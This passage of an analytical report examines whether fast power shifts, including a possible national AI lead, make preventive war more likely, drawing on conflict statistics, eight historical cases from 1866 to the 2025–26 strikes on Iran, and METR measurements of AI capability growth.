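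Bell and Johnson's measure of expected shifts explains less than 1 percent of the variance in conflict, but because war is so rare, a large expected shift can still make it much more likely. Suppose war breaks out in 0.1 percent of ordinary cases, where a case is one pair of states in one year. Suppose also that 5 percent of cases involve a large expected shift, and that war breaks out in 1 percent of those. The shift then makes war ten times as likely but explains only about 0.3 percent of the variance, since 99 percent of such cases still stay peaceful. The low figure does mean that expected shifts are a poor guide to which pairs will fight.

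The danger may also be greater than these studies can detect, because rising states choose whether to arm. In Debs and Monteiro's game, a state doesn't start a build-up if it expects its rival to notice and attack. Such cases add neither a shift nor a war to the data. The build-ups that do appear are disproportionately those that rivals were willing to tolerate or unable to stop.

### Equal and unequal opponents

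Much of the statistical evidence that an overwhelming advantage lowers the risk of war comes from comparing pairs of states at a given moment. Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992) found that wars were less likely to begin between two states when one was overwhelmingly stronger. Moul's *Power Parity, Preponderance, and War between Great Powers* (2003) similarly found that pairs of great powers were more likely to fight when they were evenly matched.

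Gibler's *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict* (2017) traces much of the general pattern to how states entered the international system. Neighbours that emerge from the same collapsing empire, for instance, are likely to be about equally strong and to have unsettled borders. Those borders might lead them to fight often even if their equality had no effect. This explanation seems to fit Moul's great powers less well, because few of them were new states.

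A weak state may also give in before a dispute begins, which appears in the record as peace. Many other unequal pairs, such as a great power and a distant island, never had anything to fight over. The low rate of war between unequal states therefore comes partly from successful deterrence, partly from submission and partly from a lack of quarrels.

If equality itself is dangerous, a faster shift in power could lower the risk of war by shortening the time two states spend near equality. At the median pace of 0.05 a year, a pair of states would take about 27 years to go from a 2:1 advantage for one to a 2:1 advantage for the other. An extremely fast shift could cover the same range in months. If the danger instead comes from the prospect of losing power, passing through equality quickly would not reduce it.

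### When the strongest state is losing its lead

A large advantage can also make preventive conflict more likely. *Unfair fights* (Schub 2017) studied pairs of rivals in which one was pursuing nuclear weapons, so the other could expect its relative power to fall. Preventive conflict was more likely when the declining state started with a larger advantage over its rival.

Schub's two reasons are that a war against a weak enemy costs less and that its outcome is less uncertain, which matters to a government that dislikes risk. Under the earlier rule for very fast shifts, a declining state tolerates a fall of 0.15 in its chance of winning if the two sides' combined costs of war are 0.2, but the same fall leads to war if its enemy is so weak that the combined costs are only 0.05.

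An earlier poster, also called *Unfair Fights*, estimates the size of the effect from 113 cases of rivals with nuclear programmes. The baseline risk of preventive conflict is 16 percent. Moving from a nearly equal pair, such as Egypt and Iraq, to a very unequal one, such as the United States and Iraq, raises the risk by an average of 21 percentage points.

Schub warns that these cases aren't a random sample. A weak state chooses whether to start a nuclear programme, and its enemy's strength may affect that choice. If the states most exposed to attack never start one, the remaining cases could mislead in either direction.

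Schub's result suggests that between two near-equal powers, such as the United States and China, only a very large expected shift would lead to preventive conflict. But a state that had just gained an enormous lead and expected its rival to catch up would be in the position that Schub finds most dangerous. The result doesn't contradict the finding that unequal pairs fight less overall, since most unequal pairs aren't about to become more equal.

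### States that fought nuclear powers

Avey counts 16 wars from 1945 to 2010 between a state with nuclear weapons and one without them, compared with 19 in which neither side had them. A state with nuclear weapons has an overwhelming advantage in destructive power over one without them, so such an advantage does not seem to keep the peace reliably.

The comparison is even less favourable to deterrence if one counts the possible pairs. In 2010, nine of the world's roughly 190 states had nuclear weapons, which makes about 1,600 pairs with one nuclear state and about 16,000 with none. But in most of the 16,000, the two states couldn't reach each other or had no reason to fight, whereas the nuclear states include the most active military powers.

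Who started these wars matters more for deterrence. Avey's list contains 29 pairs of opponents, and the non-nuclear side is listed as the initiator in only nine. These nine aren't all separate decisions to take on a nuclear power, because the October 1973 war counts as five pairs, one for each state Israel fought. In most pairs, then, the weaker side didn't begin the war, so the nuclear state's advantage didn't fail to stop an attack. Avey adds that the weaker side could often have avoided fighting by giving in, but refused.

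The nuclear state usually also had a large conventional advantage. The table shows three measures of this advantage for some of these wars. A figure above 1 means the nuclear state was ahead.

| War | Income per person | Military spending per soldier | CINC |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States–China, 1950 | 20.6 | 15.6 | 2.4 |
| Israel–Egypt, 1973 | 11.9 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| China–Vietnam, 1979 | 1.3 | no data | 13.4 |
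| United Kingdom–Argentina, 1982 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| United States–Iraq, 1991 | 17.9 | 4.6 | 16.4 |
| United States–Afghanistan, 2001 | 56.7 | 216.4 | 116.4 |

The typical gap in income per person was three to five times as large as in wars between non-nuclear states. Disputes with a nuclear state were also more likely to become wars when that state had a large conventional lead. When Avey defined a large lead as more than twice the opponent's spending per soldier, disputes above that threshold became wars nearly three times as often as those below it. The difference was small when the threshold was three times the opponent's spending.

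Avey attributes this to the limits on using nuclear weapons. A weak state poses little threat to a nuclear power's territory or government, so it can gamble that the nuclear power will settle for conventional force. A strong non-nuclear state has to be more careful, because it could do enough damage to make a nuclear strike worthwhile. A simpler explanation for some of the wars is that strong states attack weak ones because they expect to win.

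Another possibility is that strong non-nuclear states get what they want without fighting, so only weak ones go to war. Avey tests this in the book's appendix, *Counting Wars in Nuclear Monopoly*. About 90 percent of disputes ended in a draw. Among those that stayed short of war, nuclear states won 41 and their opponents won 20. The non-nuclear winners weren't the strong ones, since they typically faced an enemy that spent eight times as much per soldier as they did, compared with four times for the losers. There are few cases, but they don't support this explanation.

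In a *Book Review Roundtable* on Avey's work, Ariel Petrovics objects that nearly all his detailed case studies involve the United States, which may be unusually restrained or unusually bad at deterrence. The full list of 16 wars is somewhat broader, but the United States or Israel fought in 10 of them. Rupal Mehta, who introduces the roundtable, adds that Avey's argument assumes that the weaker state knows where its enemy's limits lie. A new technology would make those limits harder to judge.

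The wars in Avey's list are strong evidence that enormous destructive power is not enough to make weaker states submit. They are weaker evidence about an AI lead, which might be easier to use than nuclear weapons if it allowed precise attacks with few deaths. Such a lead could deter challenges that nuclear weapons don't, but it would also make aggression more tempting.

### When neither side can disarm the other

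An AI lead over a nuclear-armed rival would be decisive only if it overcame that rival's ability to retaliate. In the working paper *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Kroenig and Trager (2015) examined disputes between nuclear-armed states from 1950 to 1992. They called a pair stable if each state could reliably deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. If one couldn't, the other might be able to strike first without suffering retaliation.

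Stable pairs had a dispute in 10 percent of years, compared with 4 percent for the others. Kroenig and Trager argue that this is because a secure ability to retaliate makes nuclear war unlikely, so both sides feel safer starting smaller fights. In their view, if one side could disarm the other, both would expect even a small fight to turn nuclear and would try harder to avoid one.

One estimate, adjusted for distance, trade and other differences, is that stability raises the chance of a dispute by 952 percent. This estimate is extremely uncertain. The predicted yearly risk is 0.05 percent for unstable pairs of countries, with plausible values from almost zero to 0.4 percent, and 0.5 percent for stable pairs, with plausible values from almost zero to 3.4 percent. The data contain only 46 disputes. The analysis also doesn't adjust for alliances, although allies such as Britain and the United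 States have much less reason to threaten each other.

States might build secure arsenals because they expect trouble, so rivalry could explain both the arsenals and the disputes. Kroenig and Trager checked this by leaving out the main nuclear rivals (the United States and the Soviet Union, and India and Pakistan), and the result remained. In another test, they accounted for how likely each pair of states was to become stable, and the estimated increase fell to roughly 400 percent.

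These data are still only weak evidence about an AI race. Arsenals generally grew during the period, so pairs mostly became stable as the weaker side gained the ability to retaliate. A decisive AI lead would take that ability away from a state that already had it, giving that state a strong reason to act first. Comparing stable years with unstable ones doesn't measure the danger of moving from one to the other.

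### Land seizures

A state can seize an island or a strip of border in hours, so land grabs are the closest thing in the statistics to a very fast fait accompli. In earlier research, Altman counted 112 land grabs that took territory between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 public threats that persuaded a state to hand territory over. These counts include only successes, so they don't show what share of attempts succeeded.

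Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, found that attempts to conquer whole states became less common after 1945, but attempts to take parts of them remained more common than earlier studies had recognised. Before 1945, states often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war over it, choosing places with few or no people and no garrison.

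This choice of targets makes faits accomplis look safer than they would be in general. Suppose that seizing an empty island leads to war 10 percent of the time and seizing a vital province does so 80 percent of the time. If 95 percent of attempts are against islands and the rest are against provinces, the overall rate of war is only 13.5 percent. A state that relied on that average before seizing a province would greatly underestimate the risk. Gaining a lasting military advantage over a major rival is more like seizing a vital province than an empty island.

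Land grabs also test only part of the argument for speed, because the victim loses territory but usually keeps about the same chance of winning a war. A state that accepts a limited loss of land might not accept a loss of power that exposed it to unlimited further demands.

### Why yearly data can't settle a question about months

If a state's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.4 between February and June, a yearly data set contains one figure for the year before and one for the year after, just as it would if the fall had taken twelve months. If a war starts in the same year, the data don't show whether it came before, during or after the shift, and the claims about speed depend on that order. For example, Avey's list includes the Six-Day War of June 1967 as a war against a nuclear state, but Israel probably produced its first nuclear weapon just before or during the war.

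Successful preventive wars also bias studies of actual power shifts. If a state destroys its rival's programme, the rival never becomes stronger, so the data show a war but no shift. A shift that nobody noticed in time to prevent it appears in the data as a peaceful one. Completed shifts therefore look safer in hindsight than they were beforehand.

Bell and Johnson avoid much of this problem by using expected power. But they derive those expectations from a model of past changes in power, which is poorly suited to predicting a breakthrough. Real governments are also uncertain about the future, as Bas and Schub assume in their model.

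To test the claim about reaction time, researchers would need four dates for each case: when the first sign of the shift appeared, when the declining state recognised it, when that state could have attacked, and when the shift was complete. CINC contains none of these dates. They would also need many more cases. If fast shifts led to war 20 percent of the time and slow ones 40 percent, a study would need about 80 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Debs and Monteiro's three rapid shifts are far too few, and even their 111 military shifts would fall short. For now, the best evidence on timing comes from individual cases where documents show when a government learned of a shift and when it could have acted.

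## Historical cases: did states have time to act?

In each of the eight cases below, a government faced, or believed it faced, a rival that was growing stronger. Four held back from attacking and four used force. The dates are approximate and some are debatable, because intelligence officers often suspect a change long before their government accepts it.

| Declining state and rival | Shift began | Recognized | Debated | First major response | Time from recognition to response |
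|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Prussia | June 1866 | Early July 1866 | July 1866 | Rearmament, from 30 August 1866 | 8 weeks |
| Britain and France, and Germany | 1933 | Early 1934 (Britain) | 1934–36 | British air rearmament, from July 1934 | 5 months |
| United States and Soviet Union | 1945 | Programme in 1945, bomb in September 1949 | 1945–54 | Military build-up, from mid-1950 | 9 months after learning of the bomb |
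| Soviet Union and Germany | November 1989 | November 1989 | From January 1990 | Treaty, 12 September 1990 | 10 months |
| Israel and Iraq | 1975–76 | 1975–76 | Until October 1980 | Air strike, 7 June 1981 | About 5 years |
| Israel and Syria | About 2001 | March 2007 | March–September 2007 | Air strike, 6 September 2007 | 6 months |
| United States and Iraq | No shift | Wrongly suspected by 2002 | 2002–03 | Invasion, 20 March 2003 | 6 months after making the public case |
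| Israel and United States, and Iran | Before 2002 | 2002 | 2002–25 | Air strikes, from 13 June 2025 | Nearly 23 years |

The governments that attacked were no quicker to respond than those that didn't, so speed of response alone does not explain who used force.

### France and Prussia, 1866–70

Prussia's defeat of Austria is the best historical example of a shift in power that happened faster than a rival could respond. War broke out in mid-June 1866. Prussia won the decisive battle at Königgrätz on 3 July, and the two sides agreed a preliminary peace on 26 July and a final one on 23 August (German History in Documents and Images). Prussia now controlled northern Germany. In 1860 it had less than half of France's population (Wawro 2004, *The Franco-Prussian War*). The new North German Confederation had 30 million people to France's 38 million, and its army was a third larger than France's.

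France recognized the shift almost at once. Within days, ministers called for countermeasures, and Adolphe Thiers, a usually moderate opposition politician, wanted to declare war on Prussia immediately. On 5 July Emperor Napoleon III agreed to mobilize troops for the Rhine frontier, then changed his mind.

France's main failure was that it was not ready to act. Napoleon III had expected Austria and Prussia to go on fighting into 1867, so he had bought no supplies for a campaign in 1866. By Wawro's figures, 101,000 French soldiers were overseas, mostly in Algeria and Mexico, and scarcely 100,000 at home were ready for war. The Prussian army was three times that size. In August Napoleon demanded German land west of the Rhine. Bismarck, Prussia's prime minister, refused, and Napoleon dropped the demand.

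Napoleon III might have achieved something with the troops he had. Bismarck later claimed that even a small French force on the Rhine would have made Prussia give up its gains in Austria to protect Berlin. If he was right, France had 23 days between the battle of Königgrätz and the preliminary peace to send one, and it failed to act partly because it lost its nerve. The Spectator, a London weekly, reported on 14 July 1866 that people had expected French intervention at the start of the week but now doubted it. Its reasons included the French soldiers' awe of Prussia's breech-loading rifles and the danger that a foreign attack would unite the Germans.

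France also had plenty of warning that a war was coming. Napoleon had boasted beforehand that he would use it to enlarge France, but he misjudged how long the war would last. A state that foresees a shift in power but expects it to be slow may be no better prepared than one that doesn't foresee it at all.

The French foreign minister was already treating Prussia's gains as settled before Austria had accepted the terms. Bigelow, the American envoy in Paris, reported in *Mr. Bigelow to Mr. Seward* that the minister thought Prussia's absorption of the smaller northern states would only make legal what was already practically a fact.

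But the shift was incomplete. The southern German states, with another 8 million people and 200,000 trained soldiers, were still outside the Confederation. Napoleon warned in 1868 that French guns would "go off of themselves" if Bismarck brought those states in. France had already started to rearm. The history site Weapons and Warfare dates the decree for a new infantry rifle, with twice the range of the Prussian one, to 30 August 1866.

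Wawro describes crises in 1867 and 1868 in which France and Prussia both backed down because both wanted more time. Napoleon III needed time to reform his army, and Bismarck needed time for national feeling to spread in southern Germany. War came in July 1870, and France lost it within months.

The war of 1870 was more than a delayed preventive war. In Wawro's account, Napoleon wanted a victory to rescue his unpopular government, and Bismarck wanted a French attack to push the southern German states to join him. Still, speed had helped Prussia in 1866 by letting it fight Austria without also fighting France. That speed postponed the war with France by four years, and Prussia then fought it with most of Germany on its side.

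### Britain, France and German rearmament

Britain and France had years to stop Germany from rearming. Hitler took power in January 1933. Early in 1934, a committee of senior British officials identified Germany as the long-term enemy Britain should prepare to fight, and in July the government announced that it would expand the air force. Hitler openly introduced conscription in March 1935. In March 1936, two years after the committee identified the danger, he sent troops into the Rhineland, the German border region that treaties had closed to German forces.

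In *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, Ripsman and Levy (2008) argue that British leaders understood the Nazi threat and did not expect concessions to prevent war permanently. On this account, they chose to wait because they thought the balance of power had already shifted in Germany's favour by 1936 and that British rearmament would reverse the shift by the end of the decade.

On that view, there was nothing for a preventive war to prevent, because Britain's leaders expected their odds of winning to improve.

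They were partly mistaken about their odds in 1936, because they overestimated what German bombers could do. Believing that it is too late to stop a shift in power can keep the peace even if the belief is wrong. Here it did so for another three and a half years, after which Britain and France went to war with a much stronger Germany.

In *Preventive War*, Levy discusses another explanation, Scott Silverstone's argument that British leaders in 1936 feared even a successful attack would leave an unstable peace that people regarded as illegitimate. Levy thinks the argument is important but needs more evidence. He also points out that a leader who starts a preventive war faces the political consequences, whereas one who waits can leave them to a successor. This gives leaders a reason to wait however much warning they have.

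### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only state with nuclear weapons, and it knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build them. In June 1946 President Truman wrote himself a note in which he imagined dropping an atomic bomb on Stalin. Officials in his administration seriously discussed a preventive attack, but the United States never launched one.

One possible reason the United States didn't act before the Soviet Union had a bomb is that it misjudged how much time it had. Bas and Coe (2012) report in *Arms Diffusion and War* that American intelligence agencies expected the first Soviet test by about 1953, with a small chance of one in 1951 or 1952. Other influential analysts expected it much later. The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, and the United States detected the test in September. The agencies had little information about the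 Soviet programme and didn't know how far spies had penetrated the American one. Some analysts also wrongly believed that the United States had gained control of the supply of the necessary raw materials.

A state willing to fight to keep its nuclear monopoly may still prefer to wait while the danger seems distant. Suppose a war does the state 0.2 units of harm, losing the monopoly does 0.4, and harm counts for a tenth less if it comes a year later. Let x be the chance that the rival gets the bomb within the year. Planning to fight next year then has an expected harm of 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.2x), because the state suffers 0.4 instead of 0.2 if the rival gets the bomb first. This is less than the 0.2 from fighting now as long as x is below about 11 percent.

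Bas and Coe apply this reasoning to the late 1940s. The United States later needed about two years to build up its forces, so if it expected a Soviet bomb in 1953, it could put off preparing for a preventive war until 1951. The bomb arrived in 1949. The Americans already knew that the Soviet programme existed, but they failed to recognize how close it was to producing a bomb.

Soviet secrecy helped prevent an attack in this case, whereas in the models of hidden build-ups it often provokes attacks on suspicion. The lack of news did not alarm the Americans because they had a definite estimate that put the danger years away. Bas and Coe also cite the political scientist George Quester's claim that the Soviet Union delayed its test until it had material for more bombs, so that it would not have to face the United States with only one.

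The usual explanation for why the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union before it had nuclear weapons is that war would have been too difficult and too damaging. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home, had too few bombs for the many Soviet targets, and didn't know where to hit the nuclear programme. The Soviet army could have retaliated in Western Europe. Debs and Monteiro, among others, favour this explanation. Some scholars, including Silverstone, put more weight on moral objections to an unprovoked attack that would probably have killed millions of civilians.

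Bas and Coe reply that the United States could have rearmed in 1946–48, as it did in 1950–52, if it had thought the matter urgent. They see American weakness as partly a result of the mistaken estimate. They concede that their model can't show whether the estimate was necessary to keep the peace or whether the costs alone would have been enough. Michael Gordin, one of the historians they rely on, gives more weight to the lack of troops, aircraft and bombs.

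By the end of 1949, the United States knew about the Soviet bomb, but the Soviet arsenal was still small and would not be able to devastate American cities for several years. Some officials wanted to act before then. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly proposed starting a war to compel peace, and the government disowned his speech. Days later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, after he said that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week if ordered to.

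The argument continued under President Eisenhower. The Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device in August 1953, and in 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff raised the possibility of deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet Union became much stronger. Eisenhower rejected this. In August 1954 he told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war, and by the end of the year official policy ruled out preventive war.

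The United States decided against attacking even after it had recognized the shift, debated it for years and rebuilt its forces. This counts against the view that only a lack of time had stopped it earlier. But 1948 and 1954 aren't fully comparable, because a war in 1954 would probably have brought Soviet nuclear attacks on American allies, while a war in 1948 would not have.

The American nuclear monopoly did not make the Soviet Union submit. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. Soviet forces blockaded the western sectors of Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949, but they did not fire on the aircraft that supplied the city. Bas and Coe argue that Stalin was careful not to provoke an American attack before 1949, even as he tightened his hold on Eastern Europe, and that he became bolder once he had the bomb. Their main evidence is his approval of North Korea's invasion of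 the South in 1950 and of China's entry into that war. The departure of American troops from South Korea in 1949 and the communists' recent victory in China's civil war could also explain these decisions. The monopoly may also have prevented a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but Stalin may never have planned one.

American restraint looks more unusual when compared with early nineteenth-century New Zealand, which Bas and Coe also study. The first Māori tribes to obtain European muskets attacked tribes that had none. They expected European traders to arm the others very soon, and fighting an enemy without guns did them little harm. The United States thought its lead would last for years and that a war to preserve it would be enormous. A state that has a short lead and can use it with little harm to itself is closer to the tribes' position.

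### The Soviet Union and German unification

In 1990 the Soviet Union lost East Germany, its most important ally in Europe, to NATO, the alliance it had faced for 40 years. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November 1989. On 26 January 1990 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, discussed Germany's future with his closest advisers and accepted that the two German states would unite. By mid-July he had agreed that the united country could belong to NATO. The treaty was signed on 12 September, and Germany united on 3 October, less than 11 months after the Wall opened.

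The Soviet government could easily see what was happening, and it had the means to act. It had more than 300,000 soldiers in East Germany, thousands of nuclear weapons, and legal rights over Germany's future as one of the victors of 1945. It decided against using force, which would have meant shooting at peaceful crowds and losing the Western credit that its failing economy needed.

The Soviet Union also received concessions in return, as Benson and Smith's account of peaceful alliance formation requires. Germany agreed to limit its forces to 370,000 and not to acquire nuclear weapons, and foreign NATO troops were to stay out of the former East Germany. West Germany promised 12 billion marks towards the costs of the Soviet withdrawal and an interest-free loan of 3 billion more.

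German reunification is the best case against the view that a shift within a year leaves too little time for compensation. The parties settled the future of a country of almost 80 million people in months. They could do so partly because the Soviet Union still had troops in East Germany, which gave it something to bargain with throughout the negotiations. The last of those troops didn't leave until 1994. The Soviet nuclear arsenal also meant that losing East Germany did not expose the Soviet Union itself to conquest. A declining state would have neither protection if the shift took away its means of defence.

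### Israel's strikes on reactors in Iraq and Syria

Iraq bought its Osirak reactor openly from France in the mid-1970s, so Israel had years to decide how to respond. The Israeli government tried diplomacy. In 1979, saboteurs widely thought to be Israeli agents damaged reactor parts in France. The cabinet approved an air strike in principle in October 1980, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981.

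Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 because it believed that Iraq would soon load the reactor with nuclear fuel, and bombing it after that could spread radioactive material towards Baghdad. The last chance to attack therefore came before Iraq could have made a bomb, probably years before. A declining state can have to act long before power shifts, and a government that knows this will attack earlier.

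After the strike, Iraq secretly put far more people and money into a nuclear weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Scholars still disagree about whether the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Iraq more determined to build one.

Israel almost failed to recognize Syria's nuclear reactor in time. Syria had been building it in its eastern desert since about 2001, with North Korean help, inside a building that hid its shape from satellites. Israel obtained photographs of the interior only in March 2007. It showed them to the American government and asked the United States to destroy the site. President George W. Bush declined in July, and Israel bombed the building on 6 September, when the reactor was close to completion.

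Israel attacked Syria's reactor six months after discovering it, the shortest such interval in the table. It spent much of that time trying to persuade the Americans, and the raid took only hours. Israel already had suitable aircraft and faced a single, nearby target. It kept quiet about the strike, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. Syria did not rebuild the reactor.

If Israel had found Syria's reactor a year later, the reactor might already have been running, and a strike would have been much riskier. Syria came close to a fait accompli by concealing a slow project. The project took about six years and stayed hidden for most of that time, so concealment can protect a slow build-up as well as a fast one.

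### The invasion of Iraq in 2003

When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, there was no shift in power to stop. Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991, and the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion found no evidence that Iraq had restarted it. Levy lists fear of an Iraqi nuclear capability among the main reasons American leaders gave the public for the war.

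In 2003 the United States failed at recognition by overestimating Iraq's nuclear programme, whereas in 1949 it had underestimated the Soviet one. In 1991 inspectors had found a much larger Iraqi programme than American intelligence expected, and officials did not want to underestimate Iraq again. Inspectors left in 1998, so the American government had poor information for the next four years. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made it less willing to accept that uncertainty. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and had found no active nuclear programme, but the United States invaded before they finished.

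American leaders had poor information about both the Soviet Union in the 1940s and Iraq in 2002. They underestimated the Soviet danger and held back, but overestimated the Iraqi danger and attacked. They also expected a war against Iraq to be quick and easy, which they did not expect of a war against the Soviet Union. So being hard to observe protected a powerful state whose rival thought it was advancing slowly, but endangered a weak state whose rival suspected the worst.

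The Bush administration also had other aims, including removing Saddam Hussein, and it is hard to say how much the nuclear issue mattered. Levy is wary of the label "preventive war" because he can think of no war for which the wish to prevent a decline was a sufficient cause.

### The strikes on Iran

Iran's secret enrichment work became public in 2002. For more than two decades, other governments tried to restrain it through sanctions, sabotage and negotiation. They reached an agreement with Iran in 2015, but the United States left it in 2018. By 2025 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran would probably need less than a week to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb, although American agencies also judged that it wasn't building one.

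Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed its main enrichment sites on 22 June. Both had recognized the threat, decided to act and attacked before Iran tried to produce a bomb. Iran could have produced the material for one in less time than they could rely on having to detect the attempt and respond, which gave them a reason to attack in advance. This is strong evidence against the simple claim that a shift in power lowers the risk of war if it is too fast for other states to react.

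The timing also reflected Iran's vulnerability. In 2024 Israel had severely weakened Hezbollah, Iran's most powerful ally, and damaged Iran's air defences. An attack in 2025 was therefore likely to bring Israel fewer losses than one a few years earlier, and perhaps fewer than one a few years later.

Park (2026), in *Nuclear Opportunism and the Strategic Ceiling*, goes further and interprets the attack as a nuclear-armed state exploiting its advantage. In Park's account, Israel expected its arsenal to limit how far Iran would dare to retaliate, and it wanted to restore its prestige as well as stop an Iranian bomb. Park accepts that Israel also feared a change in the regional balance. Both motives favored attacking, so we can't tell from the attack how much each contributed. If Park is right, though, an overwhelming advantage made the stronger side more willing to fight, even while it limited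 the weaker side's response.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew well, but they also made the rest of the programme much harder to observe. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) recounts that Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, and Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025.

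A second, much larger war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel again attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that this war too has involved strikes on nuclear facilities. The American government's reasons ranged from preventing an Iranian bomb to changing the regime, so the war was only partly preventive. But it came only eight months after a campaign that President Trump said had obliterated the nuclear programme.

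Diplomacy had not ended the conflict by early December 2026. According to Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026), two major diplomatic efforts between February and August paused the fighting but produced no lasting agreement. In September, negotiators discussed a phased deal in which Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz and the United States would lift its blockade, as The Straits Times reported in *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz and end US blockade* (2026).

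Iran told the IAEA in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press report *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026). Without inspections, Iran's enemies have more reason to suspect a hidden programme and attack again, and that threat gives Iran more reason to keep refusing inspections.

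### How far the cases support the claim about speed

Direct support for the claim about reaction time would come from a case in which a declining state wanted to attack, had the means to, and ran out of time. France in 1866 comes closest. The United States in 1949 is a possible second example, if it would have fought had it known when the Soviet Union would get the atomic bomb. Britain and France in the 1930s and the Soviet Union in 1990 had time and chose not to fight, so their restraint is not evidence of what speed can prevent.

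The cases also suggest roughly how fast a shift would have to be to leave too little time for an attack. Israel took six months in 2007 to move from discovery to attack, and it could have moved faster if it hadn't first turned to the United States. France would have had to act within 23 days in 1866. A shift that took a year from its first clear sign would have left both Israel in 2007 and the United States in 2002–03 enough time to attack. A shift that took a few weeks might not have, unless the declining state had prepared beforehand.

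All four uses of force were against much weaker states without nuclear weapons. In the other four cases, the rival was a major power or was backed by one, and no attack followed. Levy's other examples suggest that strength does not always protect a rival from preventive war. He sees a preventive motive in Japan's attack on Russia in 1904, Germany's decision for war in 1914 and Japan's attack on the United States in 1941, when Japan was the weaker side.

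One of Levy's examples also involved a fast shift. In September 1955 Egypt announced a large purchase of Soviet-made arms from Czechoslovakia. Israel at first could not get comparable weapons from France or the United States, and its leaders thought another war was inevitable. Israel attacked Egypt in October 1956, 13 months after the announcement. Prevention was only one of several motives, since Britain and France planned the attack with Israel. But the case shows that a state can respond to a sudden shift with a full war as well as a raid on a single building.

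Eight well-known cases can't show how often shifts in power lead to war. They leave out build-ups that nobody discovered, and a government's plans for an attack are easier to learn about if it carried them out. The cases also include several kinds of shift, such as a new reactor, a larger army and the loss of an ally, which change a state's chance of winning a war by different amounts and at different speeds.

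States that held back during a shift sometimes ended up at war later anyway. France and Prussia fought four years after 1866, and Britain and France were at war with Germany three and a half years after the Rhineland crisis. Using force settled the matter no more reliably. Iraq rebuilt its nuclear program in secret after the 1981 strike, and Iran was at war again within a year of the first strikes on it. Even so, Israel and the United States have sometimes been willing to strike to gain a delay.

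Levy also gives a reason to expect states to use force more often when power shifts faster. Besides leaving less time for a deal, a rapid shift leaves the declining state less time to rearm or find allies. Leaders who don't know how far a rival will rise may also take a fast rise as a sign of a large one. Britain could choose to rearm in 1936 because it expected to have several years to do it. A state that expected to fall permanently behind within months would not have had that choice.

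## How fast AI is advancing and how much of it rivals can see

Judging by the historical cases, an unprepared rival will have too little time to attack only if the power shift is complete within weeks, or at most a few months, of its first clear sign. AI models are now improving fast enough for a lead of a few months to matter. Military strength probably changes more slowly, because armed forces have to build what the models make possible and learn to use it.

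### How fast the models are improving

The most widely shared measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year. METR (2026) reported in January that the doubling time from 2019 to 2025 was about seven months, a little more than a threefold increase in a year.

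If AI progress speeds up, a country that stays six months behind a rival will fall further behind in what its models can do. When the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every seven months, the leading country's models can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as the other's. When it doubles every 3.6 months, the ratio is 3.2, and if the doubling time halved again, the ratio would be ten.

METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete are rough. When it revised its tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Its best estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model, was a little over five hours, but plausible values ranged from under three hours to over twelve. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated how long the rest would take.

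Most of the tasks also have answers that a computer can check. METR's November update included some that don't, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models tried to design new tests of AI, but METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research group Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes training easier, and warns that the faster progress may not extend to other fields. Judging an enemy's intentions, or choosing which weapons to develop, is more like the tasks on which models still lag.

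Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares benchmark trends with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. Extrapolating from benchmarks suggested that the best models in September could complete 27-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. The companies' data suggested about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Comparing the same models, rather than the best ones, reduces the gap to a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. A constant gap wouldn't change the pace of progress, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied. Anthropic, which may be ahead of both, has not published comparable data.

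### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

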